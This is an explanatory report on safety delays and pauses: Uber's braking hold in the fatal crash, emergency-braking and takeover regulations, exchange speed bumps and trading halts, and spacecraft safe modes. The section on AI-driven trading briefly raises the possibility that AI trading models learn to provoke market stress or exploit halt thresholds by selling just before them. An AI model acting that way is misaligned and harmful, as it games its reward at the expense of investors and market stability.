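| Deceleration builds up at 20 m/s³, to at most 7 m/s² | about 24 mph |
| 7 m/s² at once | about 18 mph |
| 0.92 g at once | stops with about a metre to spare |

The police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that stretch of road. Under Uber's jerk limit, which capped how quickly deceleration could increase, the car would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time left.

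These figures are idealized. Real brakes take a moment to respond, which could easily use up the last metre. But the woman was walking, so a slower car might have given her time to get clear.

Removing only the hold would have achieved even less than the second row suggests. The system could not have prevented the crash within its braking limits, so it would not have braked hard. It would only have sounded the alert and started its gradual slowdown a second earlier.

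The hold would have mattered far more in a car allowed to brake at full power. Such a car could only just have stopped in time by braking at once. If it had waited a second and then braked at 0.92 g, it would have hit her at about 36 mph.

### The other causes

The failure to predict the woman's path used up more time than the hold did. Even within Uber's braking limits, the car could have stopped from 44.6 mph in about 42 metres, so it needed to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The radar had detected her 3.5 seconds earlier. If the system had predicted her path correctly by the time it needed to brake, ordinary braking would have been enough and the hold would never have started.

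Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software and reported that the new version would have recognized a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The result comes from the company's own simulation of a crash it had already studied, but it is consistent with the distance available. Stopping from 44.6 mph in the remaining 80 metres or so would require a deceleration of only about 2.5 m/s².

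The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit could not resolve conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulation, the factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

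The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down about 6 seconds before impact, then up again about 1 second before. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. They also blamed Uber for failing to guard against people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one.

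An alert at the start of the hold, 1.2 seconds before impact, might not have helped much. Earlier in the same trip, the operator took control three seconds after the system warned her that it was about to disengage.

### Removing the hold

Uber shortened the hold in stages, checking the effects, and then removed it. By December 2018, when the company resumed testing on public roads, the system also braked to reduce the severity of crashes it could not avoid, and its jerk limit had risen to 20 m/s³. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had caused no more hard braking than before.

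This is limited evidence that the hold was unnecessary, because the new tests took place on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. At 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph. A slower car can therefore get much closer to a possible obstacle, and collect more readings, before it has to brake hard. Uber had also improved the system's tracking, and that alone could have reduced false alarms.

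The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action might be technically reasonable in an experimental system. It objected to combining that delay with a design that did not brake when braking could only make a crash less severe. This combination left the car dependent on a person who might not be watching.

### Warning before braking

Most automatic emergency braking systems in ordinary cars warn the driver first and brake late. In Volvo's simulation, the warning came 1.1 seconds before the car braked. The delay gives the driver a chance to respond while the car can still stop, and the car can brake without the driver's permission.

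UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in cars and vans, requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking for another vehicle. If the system cannot anticipate the collision that early, the warning may start at the same time as the braking. For pedestrians, the warning may always start with the braking. The 0.8-second requirement therefore doesn't delay braking when the system detects a collision late. Uber's system, by contrast, delayed braking without giving a warning.

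Europe's first emergency braking rules for heavy vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 347/2012* (2012), also required warnings before the emergency braking phase. Systems had to be designed to avoid automatic braking where the driver would not recognize an impending collision, and emergency braking could not start more than three seconds before the predicted collision.

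In the United States, the FMVSS 127 standard will require emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, confirmed that the requirement covers braking for vehicles and pedestrians and a forward collision warning. The warning must be both visible and audible. According to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian.

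Manufacturers currently have until September 1, 2029, to comply. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 1, 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests of 2025 models in which the systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. Safety advocates called the extension unnecessary.

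### Braking for no reason

A system that has to prevent collisions at higher speeds must commit itself earlier. With a stationary car ahead, the latest moment to start braking is

time before collision = speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A car braking at 0.9 g must start about 0.6 seconds before impact at 25 mph, and 1.6 seconds before at 62 mph, to avoid hitting a stationary obstacle. A driver can often steer around the obstacle later than that, because moving two metres sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. At 62 mph, the system therefore has to brake about 0.7 seconds before the driver's last chance to swerve, when the driver may be about to change lanes anyway.

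Carmakers have made this kind of objection. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, quotes the head of their trade association, John Bozzella, warning that the standard would make cars unpredictable and erratic. The association sued to block the rule in early 2025, and the case is still pending. Its members would bear the cost of complying, which NHTSA estimated at $354 million a year. NHTSA also estimated the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

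The US standard includes two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches. The plate reflects radar strongly. In the other, the car drives between two parked cars. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver. These tests can catch a crude detector, but they cover few of the things that might trigger false braking in ordinary traffic.

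The UN rule is broader but less exact. UNECE (2021), the UN commission that oversees the regulation, amended it to require that systems be designed to avoid emergency braking when there is no risk of an imminent collision. In the original text, UNECE reasoned that false warnings and false braking should not be so common that they encourage drivers to switch the system off.

Truck drivers have reported some of the worst false activations. *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking trade magazine Land Line, describes braking set off by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a curve. In 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks, which is still open, after 18 complaints, some about trucks that came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* mentions a truck that jackknifed on a snowy Michigan highway after its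 brakes came on for no reason. Complaints show that false braking can be dangerous, but not how often it happens or how many crashes the same systems prevented.

A longer confirmation window would prevent only some of these activations, because a shadow or a guardrail can look like an obstacle for as long as it is in view.

### Ten seconds to take over

Emergency braking supports a person who is already driving. Some newer cars let the driver stop watching the road, and signal them to take over when the system nears the limits of what it can handle. UN Regulation 157 has covered these systems since 2021. It first allowed them at up to 60 kilometres per hour on roads such as motorways, and the limit rose to 130 in 2023.

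The regulation calls the request to take over a transition demand. The car keeps driving itself during the demand and must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car may start a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally a gentle stop with its hazard lights on, but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. It may start the manoeuvre immediately if the car or the driving system has a severe failure.

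For an event the car can predict, such as the end of a motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. Deceleration during the gentle stop is no more than 4 m/s². A car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop, so it must issue the demand at least 524 metres in advance. At 60 kilometres per hour, the total is about 200 metres.

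The radar on Uber's test car had a range of 180 metres. A car with similar sensors could not detect the end of its permitted road in time at either speed, so it would have to rely on a map. If a pedestrian steps out or the car ahead brakes hard, there is no time for a ten-second request. The regulation therefore requires the car to respond to an imminent collision by braking or steering, without waiting for the driver.

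### How long drivers take

Most measurements of takeover time come from driving simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. They were slower when they had been using a handheld device.

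Ten seconds looks generous compared with that average, but a rule also has to suit the slowest drivers. Eriksson and Stanton put 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph and let them take over when they felt ready. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had only been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading, but the slowest driver took more than 25 seconds. Some of the long times may reflect a lack of urgency, because the drivers had no hazard to avoid.

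Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally drove worse.

Drivers also need time to regain full control after taking hold of the wheel. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues switched off the automation in a simulator either at regular intervals or when drivers had looked away from the road for some time. In both cases, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. A driver could therefore respond in under ten seconds and still be steering poorly half a minute later.

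The simulator results may be too optimistic for real roads, because volunteers know that researchers are watching and that something will probably happen, whereas someone an hour into a quiet motorway journey may be much less ready. The results may instead be too pessimistic, because people in a simulator cannot get hurt and may treat a request to take over less seriously.

A longer window would suit more drivers, but the car would have to keep driving safely throughout. At 130 kilometres per hour, a 20-second window would raise the minimum notice from 524 to 885 metres. What the car does after a missed deadline also matters. Under Regulation 157, a driver who needs 12 seconds finds the car already slowing down under control and can still take over. The main danger is that the car stops in a motorway lane with traffic approaching from behind. An experimental car that gave up control after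 the same ten seconds would be far more dangerous.

### Cars with nobody to ask

On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle regulations, lists the new UN regulation as number 185. Manufacturers have to run a safety management system and present a safety case, an argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

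A car with no driver has no one to answer a ten-second takeover request, so it needs a fallback that doesn't rely on a person. A late amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) replaced the term "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with wording about a fallback to a "mitigated risk condition". The document also covers where a user is looking, which matters for systems that can hand control to a person.

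A manufacturer can use a safety case to justify different waiting times for different situations. A car that loses a camera at walking pace might reasonably spend several seconds confirming the fault, but at motorway speed it might need to start slowing at once. The regulator then has to judge whether the evidence supports those choices, which is harder than timing the car against a ten-second rule. Some driverless cars can also stop and ask a remote worker for help, but they must first reach a safe place to wait.

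## Speed bumps and trading halts in financial markets

A stock exchange can pause immediately, unlike a driverless car, which must first find somewhere safe to stop. Exchanges use two kinds of pause. A speed bump delays each order by microseconds or milliseconds, too briefly for a person to notice. A trading halt stops everyone from trading for anywhere from a few seconds to the rest of the day, usually after prices have moved sharply. The standard 15-minute halt of the whole US stock market lasts about 2.6 million times as long as the best-known speed bump, the 350-microsecond delay at the US exchange IEX.

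### One order through the coil

Market makers are firms that constantly offer both to buy and to sell a security, earning the spread, which is the difference between the two prices. Their offers, called quotes, stay on an exchange until someone accepts them. When a price moves on one exchange, market makers have to update their quotes on the others. Until they do, faster traders can profit from the difference by accepting the old, or stale, quotes, which is called latency arbitrage. Information takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey, according to *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a US appeals court opinion (Rosenbaum, 2026).

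IEX sends every incoming order through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre. Suppose a market maker is offering shares on IEX at $50.00 when the price elsewhere jumps to $50.05. The times in the table are invented but plausible.

| Microseconds after the jump | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The price rises on another exchange |
| 200 | The news reaches IEX's computers and a fast trader nearby |
| 210 | The trader's order to buy at $50.00 enters the coil |
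| 250 | IEX's software raises the market maker's offer |
| 560 | The order leaves the coil and finds nothing for sale at $50.00 |

Without the coil, the order would have arrived 40 microseconds before the software could act, and the market maker would have lost five cents a share.

The coil would achieve little by itself, because the market maker's own updates also have to pass through it. Software on the far side of the coil provides the protection. It receives other exchanges' prices without the delay and looks for signs that a price is about to change, so it can sometimes act before the change is complete.

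In an earlier case about IEX's stock exchange, the company showed that 24 percent of its trading took place during the 0.007 percent of the trading day (about 1.6 seconds) when its software detected signs that a price was about to change. The court accepted this as evidence of latency arbitrage because ordinary investors could hardly have timed their orders so precisely.

### A race that speed does not end

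Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), blame this race on exchanges processing orders one at a time. In their model, N equally fast firms see the same public news at the same moment. One of them has a quote on the exchange and tries to cancel it, while the others, the snipers, try to accept it first. The firm with the quote wins one race in N.

In a simplified version, *a* investors arrive each hour and each pays the market maker half the spread, *h*. The price also jumps *b* times an hour by an amount J, which is larger than *h*. The hourly incomes, for a quote of one share, are

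market maker: a × h − b × (J − h) × (N − 1)/N

each sniper: b × (J − h)/N

A firm can choose either role, so in equilibrium the two incomes are equal, which gives

a × h = b × (J − h)

With 100 investors and 20 five-cent jumps an hour, *h* is 0.83 cents and the spread is about 1.7 cents. If there are ten firms, each earns about 8 cents an hour. Together they earn 83 cents, which is what the investors pay.

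Neither the number of firms nor their speed appears in the last equation. More competition therefore doesn't narrow the spread, and firms keep spending their income on faster equipment to win a prize that doesn't shrink. The economists found a similar pattern in trading between Chicago futures on the S&P 500 share index and a New York fund that tracks the same index. From 2005 to 2011, the duration of a typical arbitrage opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit on each one stayed about the same.

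Their alternative is the frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matches them all at a single price. A trader who is 100 microseconds faster than the market maker gains an advantage only if the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, or one time in 1,000. Even then, several traders chasing the same stale quote have to outbid one another, which pushes the price towards its new value. *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, a set of slides on the proposal, also mentions intervals of 10 milliseconds, which would give the faster trader an advantage one time in 100.

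In a letter to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), Budish, Cramton and Shim predicted that batch auctions would also make small flash crashes less likely, because more buyers and sellers would be willing to post quotes. But batch auctions require an exchange to change how it matches every trade. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) describes speed bumps as a marginal, easy change, which helps explain why many more exchanges have adopted them than batch auctions. In 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange replaced auctions every few seconds with continuous trading.

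### Slowing everyone or only some

A symmetric speed bump delays all orders, whereas an asymmetric one exempts some, usually those of market makers. The distinction is not always clear. IEX, for example, delays all incoming messages but can reprice certain orders already on the exchange without delay.

The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced an asymmetric speed bump on September 21, 2015. It delayed most orders by a random one to three milliseconds, but not quotes above a minimum size or market makers' cancellations of those quotes.

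Alpha's random delay matters most to large investors, whose software splits an order among several exchanges. Suppose a pension fund wants 4,000 shares and sends orders for 1,000 to each of four exchanges. Three of the orders trade immediately while the fourth is still waiting at Alpha. Alpha's fastest market makers see the other trades, guess that a large investor is buying, and cancel their quotes. The fund could offset a fixed delay of one millisecond by sending Alpha's order one millisecond early. Because the delay is random, an order sent two milliseconds early may arrive up to a millisecond before or after the others.

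*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that quoted spreads across the main Canadian exchanges widened by 0.24 cents after the change. If investors paid the whole increase, buying and later selling 10,000 shares would cost them an extra $24. Fast market makers earned more on Alpha than on a rival exchange with similar fees, while slower ones did worse on Alpha. Alpha's share of trading fell from just under 15 percent to about 4 percent in the first week, then recovered to 8 or 9 percent by December.

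*Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews et al., 2018) examined the same change and found no material effect on trading costs across the market. Effective spreads, which measure what investors actually pay, narrowed slightly. The average trade grew from 150 shares to 260 on Alpha and by about 5 percent across the market. Institutional investors who used Alpha heavily paid slightly more per trade but completed more of their orders.

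Anderson and colleagues, who worked at Canada's central bank and the investment industry's regulator, had confidential records that identified individual trading desks, so they could separate small investors' orders more reliably. Chen and colleagues relied mainly on public data, but they could compare Alpha with the rival exchange. Alpha also changed its fees, and brokers no longer had to route orders to it when it had the best price, which makes the delay's effect harder to isolate. The evidence that the delay helped Alpha's fastest market makers is stronger than the evidence that it made trading more expensive for everyone else.

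Alpha later replaced its random delay with a fixed delay of one millisecond (TSX, 2023), which lets investors' software time its orders again.

In June 2019, the German derivatives exchange Eurex began delaying orders that would trade immediately against existing quotes in French and German share options. Le Moign (2024), in *Securing Passive Liquidity*, compared trades in French options before and after the change and found that liquidity on Eurex, the ease of trading without moving the price, improved significantly. The designers wanted this result, since protecting market makers encourages them to offer better prices or larger amounts.

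Optiver's *The verdict is in for Eurex's passive liquidity protection* also reported better liquidity three years after the launch and urged Eurex to extend the delay to more products. Optiver is a market maker and benefits from the protection. The futures industry association FIA (2019) reported complaints that delaying only some messages would make it harder for customers to understand how exchanges filled their orders.

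### IEX Options and the Citadel case

An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell a security at a set price by a set date. US exchanges list about 11,000 stocks and similar securities but about 1.5 million options, so when one stock's price changes, a market maker may have to update hundreds or thousands of option quotes. Stale quotes are therefore a bigger problem for options than for stocks.

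On September 18, 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved IEX Options, a new exchange with the same 350-microsecond delay. Market makers can let the exchange's software cancel or reprice a quote when a price change is about to make it unprofitable. Global Trading's *SEC approves IEX Options launch despite "Citadel' securities campaign* (2025) reported support from smaller market makers and academics, and opposition from some large market makers and exchanges.

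Citadel Securities, which handles about 30 percent of US stock options trading, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the approval. Its lawyer argued at the April 2026 hearing that the rule favoured one sophisticated group of traders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026). The software protects market makers when a price is about to move against them, but leaves their quotes unchanged when the move would help them. Citadel also objected that brokers generally have to send orders to the exchange showing the best price, even if that price disappears before the order arrives.

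On May 29, 2026, the court rejected all of Citadel's arguments. Rosenbaum reasoned that an order in the coil has not yet reached the exchange, so a market maker whose quote changes in the meantime is not backing out of a completed match. Market makers also have a duty to keep quoting across many options, which gave the SEC a reasonable basis for protecting them in particular.

The parties also disagreed about how often the protection would operate. IEX estimated that it would affect quotes for less than 0.001 percent of the day on average, or under a quarter of a second. For some options, the figure could reach 0.2 percent, or about 47 seconds. Citadel wanted the SEC to count the affected orders, because trading might cluster in those moments. The court accepted the SEC's view that such a count would be misleading, because an effective tool will block many arbitrage orders. But a count that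 separated arbitrage orders from others would show how often the software also blocks ordinary investors' orders.

The ruling is weak evidence that the speed bump will improve the options market. Notice & Comment's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed* points out that the judges deferred to the SEC on both whether the problem existed and whether the speed bump would solve it. The SEC relied heavily on letters from market makers because the exchange was not yet operating and had no trading data of its own.

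OCC (2026), the clearing house for US options, reported that IEX Options launched on October 2, 2026. IEX's *Trading Hours and Holidays* lists a tentative schedule for adding securities in six stages, the last on October 30. Researchers will soon be able to compare spreads in the same options before and after they began trading on the exchange.

### Five seconds on May 6, 2010

Unlike a speed bump, which delays every order, a trading halt occurs only when something triggers it. One of the shortest halts on record came during the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when US share prices fell by 5 or 6 percent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss almost as quickly.

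The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC published a joint account of the May 6, 2010, flash crash that September. At 2:32 p.m., with the market already down, a fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

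At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the futures for five seconds. The price had fallen 1.7 percent in the previous 15 seconds. The safeguard takes effect when the next trades could set off a chain of automatic sell orders and push the price beyond a set range. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The timing and the mechanism are consistent with the pause having caused the recovery, although a single episode cannot prove it. Five seconds is too short for people to confer, but it is about 14,000 times as long as IEX's speed bump, and it gave trading programs time to detect that the price had become attractive. It also interrupted the loop in which more trading led to more selling.

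The pause covered only the futures. Many individual stocks kept falling, partly because trading firms' own systems had detected the extreme prices and stopped buying. The firms protected themselves but left the market without buyers, much as solar plants can endanger a power grid by disconnecting together. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share. A market-wide halt would have stopped sellers as well as buyers, but the circuit breaker of the time required a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by about 9 percent at its lowest point.

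### The US limits today

US exchanges now have price limits for individual stocks and circuit breakers for the whole market. The single-stock limits in the table apply to large companies whose shares cost more than $3.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A stock reaches a price 5% from its recent average and stays at that limit for 15 seconds | 5-minute pause in that stock |
| S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close | 15-minute halt in all stocks |
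| S&P 500 falls 13% | Another 15-minute halt |
| S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The 7 and 13 percent halts apply only before 3:25 p.m., because a later halt would leave little time to trade before the market closes at 4. Shares in most smaller companies have a 10 percent limit, and cheaper shares have wider ones. The exchanges also widen some limits near the end of the day.

The single-stock rule combines a price limit with a confirmation window. If a stock has averaged $100 over the past five minutes, nobody may trade it below $95. If a mistaken sell order pushes the price to $95 but buyers take all the shares on offer within seconds, trading continues. Trading pauses only if sellers are still waiting at the limit after 15 seconds, which suggests that the fall is more than the effect of one mistaken order.

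The price limits can cause problems when many stocks reach them at once. On August 24, 2015, they triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds. A fund's price should follow the value of the shares it owns. Traders could not work out that value while some of those shares were paused, and some funds fell much further than their holdings.

### Knight Capital

Price limits apply to the whole market or to individual stocks, so a firm can lose control of its own software without triggering them. Before August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician missed the eighth. When the market opened that day, orders meant for the new code activated an old, unused function on the eighth server. The function kept sending orders because it no longer detected when they had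 been filled.

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It built up unwanted positions of roughly $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute, and had to sell itself to a competitor within months.

The single-stock circuit breakers then in force generally triggered when a price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Knight's trades were spread over many stocks, some bought and others sold, so the firm could lose a fortune without moving most of the prices that far. The index hardly moved either. Even if trading in one stock had been paused, the faulty server could have kept trading the rest.

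A limit on Knight's own orders or total holdings would have worked better, because the error was obvious in both. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent employees 97 emails about the error, but these were not designed as alarms, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old function on those servers too. A pause in the firm's trading would have let them look for the fault without losing more money.

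A firm's own limits can stop only part of an erroneous order. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created a basket worth $444 billion. The trader was able to dismiss a warning without reading all of it. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket, and the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order.

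### The magnet effect

Traders know the thresholds that trigger a halt, so they may sell sooner when one is about to begin. Economists call this the magnet effect. The other delays in this report mostly avoid this problem. For example, a heart does not beat faster because a defibrillator is about to act.

Suppose a fund must sell shares today to repay its investors and would lose 3 percent of their value if it could not. The market will close for the day if it falls 7 percent. If the market is down 4 percent and the chance of closure is 10 percent, the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 percent. If the market is down 6.5 percent and the chance is 50 percent, the expected cost is 1.5 percent. The fund would then accept a price up to 1.5 percent lower to sell immediately, and if enough others did the same, their sales would push the market past the threshold.

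Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed formally in 1994 that traders who fear a halt may bring their trades forward, which makes prices more variable and the halt more likely. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing reached a similar result in a 2024 model of a market-wide circuit breaker, in which volatility rises as the price nears the threshold and the market is more likely to reach it than it would be without the breaker.

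The data on the magnet effect are less consistent. David Cho and colleagues (2003) studied Taiwan, where prices could then move no more than 7 percent a day. They found that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but the evidence for a similar effect near the lower limit was weak. This doesn't fit well with the usual explanation of the magnet effect, which is panic selling. The effect is also hard to separate from ordinary momentum, since whatever pushed a price close to its limit may keep pushing it.

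On January 4, 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after its main index of large companies fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. The index reached both thresholds on the first day, falling the last two percentage points in about six minutes of trading after the halt. On January 7, it fell 5 percent within the first 15 minutes, and the market closed for the day about two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker that evening, after four trading days.

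Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency and the expected end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Still, the speed of the second fall on both days suggests that people were rushing to sell. Because the two thresholds were so close together, the first halt warned investors that the market might soon shut.

The first two US thresholds, 7 and 13 percent, are six points apart. In March 2020, the 7 percent breaker halted trading on four days, but the market never fell 13 percent. On two of those days it closed more than 9 percent down, so with a gap of two points, as in China, it would have shut early on both. A working group of exchanges and other market participants reviewed the four halts and found no significant magnet effect. The exchanges have an interest in that conclusion because they run the breakers, but the contrast with China also fits the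 theory that investors are less alarmed when the second threshold is far from the first.

### Do pauses calm the market?

Supporters often say a halt gives traders time to cool off. Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin tested this idea in 1994 with halts in individual stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. They compared each halt with a similar price move in the same stock that had not led to a halt. On the first full day after a halt, volume was 230 percent higher than after the comparison moves, and volatility was 50 to 115 percent higher. Most of these halts followed news, so part of the difference may come from news that the comparison could not account for.

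Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath (2019) studied the single-stock pauses that US exchanges introduced after the 2010 flash crash. Volatility and spreads increased after these pauses, but the pauses also tended to break the price trend and helped traders find a new price. This is arguably more important than reducing volatility, because wide swings around a sensible price do less harm than a smooth fall to a penny.

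Halts also cause harms that volatility figures don't measure. An investor who needs cash cannot sell, and a trader who hedges shares with futures may be able to trade only one of the two. If one market halts while a related one stays open, sellers can move to the open market. This is a reason to coordinate halts, as the US now does between shares and share-index futures.

### Halts and AI-driven trading

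Financial authorities have begun to ask whether these safeguards will suit trading by more capable AI. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund urged regulators and exchanges to consider whether they needed new or modified circuit breakers for flash crashes that AI might cause. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in February 2025 that widespread use of generative AI in trading could lead to herding and greater volatility.

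In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the possibility that AI models could learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. A halt would limit the damage from one such episode, but a model trained to make money could learn to profit from the halt, for example by selling just before a published threshold. That selling would produce a magnet effect even without fear among investors.

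In April 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority proposed more detailed standards for how exchanges set and disclose their circuit breakers. The standards would apply regardless of whether AI placed the orders. In January 2026, a UK parliamentary committee called for the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests based on AI-driven market shocks. Such tests could examine whether several AI systems would stop buying at the same moment, as trading firms did in 2010, and whether they would still resume buying after a five-second pause.

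## Safe modes, what triggers them and what they cost

A trading halt leaves everyone's shares where they are until trading resumes, but many machines cannot stop so completely. A spacecraft has to keep its solar panels facing the Sun even when it does nothing else, and a driverless car that stops may block an ambulance. Such systems may instead switch to a safe mode, in which only a few functions run.

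### How a machine detects its own faults

A spacecraft runs many fault monitors, small programs that each compare a reading with a threshold. Most also count bad readings and respond only after several in a row, so a heater that briefly lowers the battery voltage when it switches on doesn't trigger them.

A monitoring program cannot report that the computer running it has frozen, so engineers add a watchdog timer, a hardware counter that the software must reset at regular intervals. If the software hangs, the counter runs out and restarts the computer. The interval has to be longer than the software's longest normal task, or the timer will restart a computer that is only busy.

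Many spacecraft also have a command-loss timer, which runs for days. Every command from Earth resets it. If none arrives before the timer runs out, the software treats the radio receiver as failed and switches to a backup. Controllers therefore have to send a command now and then even when they want nothing done.

A spacecraft's first response to a fault is usually small, such as switching to a spare sensor. It enters safe mode if that fails, or if the fault threatens its power, temperature or communications. The software can do this without identifying the cause. According to Surf Wiki's *Safe mode in spacecraft*, cosmic rays can create false signals in the electronics, so a spacecraft may enter safe mode even when nothing is broken.

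### Into safe mode and back

A spacecraft in safe mode switches off non-essential equipment and holds an orientation that keeps it powered, at a stable temperature and able to receive commands (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019, *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*).

A spacecraft enters safe mode automatically, but controllers usually have to approve its return to normal. They restore contact, download the fault records, look for the cause and switch the systems back on in stages. They can often take their time. Behind the Black's *Chandra in safe mode* reports that the Jupiter probe Juno was still in safe mode two days after it flew past Earth in 2013. Its team had found no failed parts but wanted to investigate thoroughly before restoring everything.

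Entering safe mode can itself go wrong. On December 20, 1998, NASA's NEAR spacecraft started an engine burn that was supposed to prepare it to orbit the asteroid Eros. Hayden and Tumer (2005), in *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events*, identify the two errors behind what followed, a low threshold and a missing command:

1. The engine started with a brief sideways jolt, which was normal for this spacecraft.
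2. The jolt exceeded a safety threshold that engineers had set too low, so the fault-protection software shut the engine down.
3. The software ran a stored script for aborted burns. Because a command was missing, the script left the thrusters in control instead of the reaction wheels, which turn a spacecraft without using fuel.
4. The spacecraft tumbled and lost contact with Earth for 27 hours. Its thrusters fired thousands of times and used 29 kilograms of fuel.
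5. It finally settled into its most basic safe mode, with its panels toward the Sun, and controllers regained contact.

NEAR flew past Eros three days later and did not enter orbit until February 2000, 13 months late.

The engine shutdown was spurious. A counter that ran longer than the jolt would probably have prevented it, but the count had to be short because an engine that really pushes off-centre soon sets a spacecraft spinning. The script error wasted the fuel. A script that runs only after an aborted burn is almost never used in flight, so engineers have to find its errors in tests on the ground.

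### How often it happens and what it costs

Pujari, Imken and Lightsey used records of 240 safe-mode entries by 21 interplanetary spacecraft, going back to Galileo, which launched in 1989. In their fitted model, entries are 245 days apart on average and recovery takes about 56 hours. Recovery alone would therefore take up about 1 percent of a mission.

The fitted curves also imply that safe mode entries tend to cluster. The chance of another entry is about 16 percent in the first 30 days after the last one, but 10 percent in the 30 days after a year without one. About 95 percent of recoveries take two days on average, and the other 5 percent take about nine.

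A spacecraft also loses time before anyone notices the problem. Pujari and colleagues simulated a six-year Mars mission with one radio contact every three days. In 99.7 percent of the simulated missions, the spacecraft lost no more than 82 to 85 days in total, depending on the model. A rough calculation from the same figures gives an average of about 40 days, with a little over four days lost in each of nine safe mode entries. The simulation leaves out entries that follow directly from an earlier one, so a spacecraft with a recurring fault could lose more.

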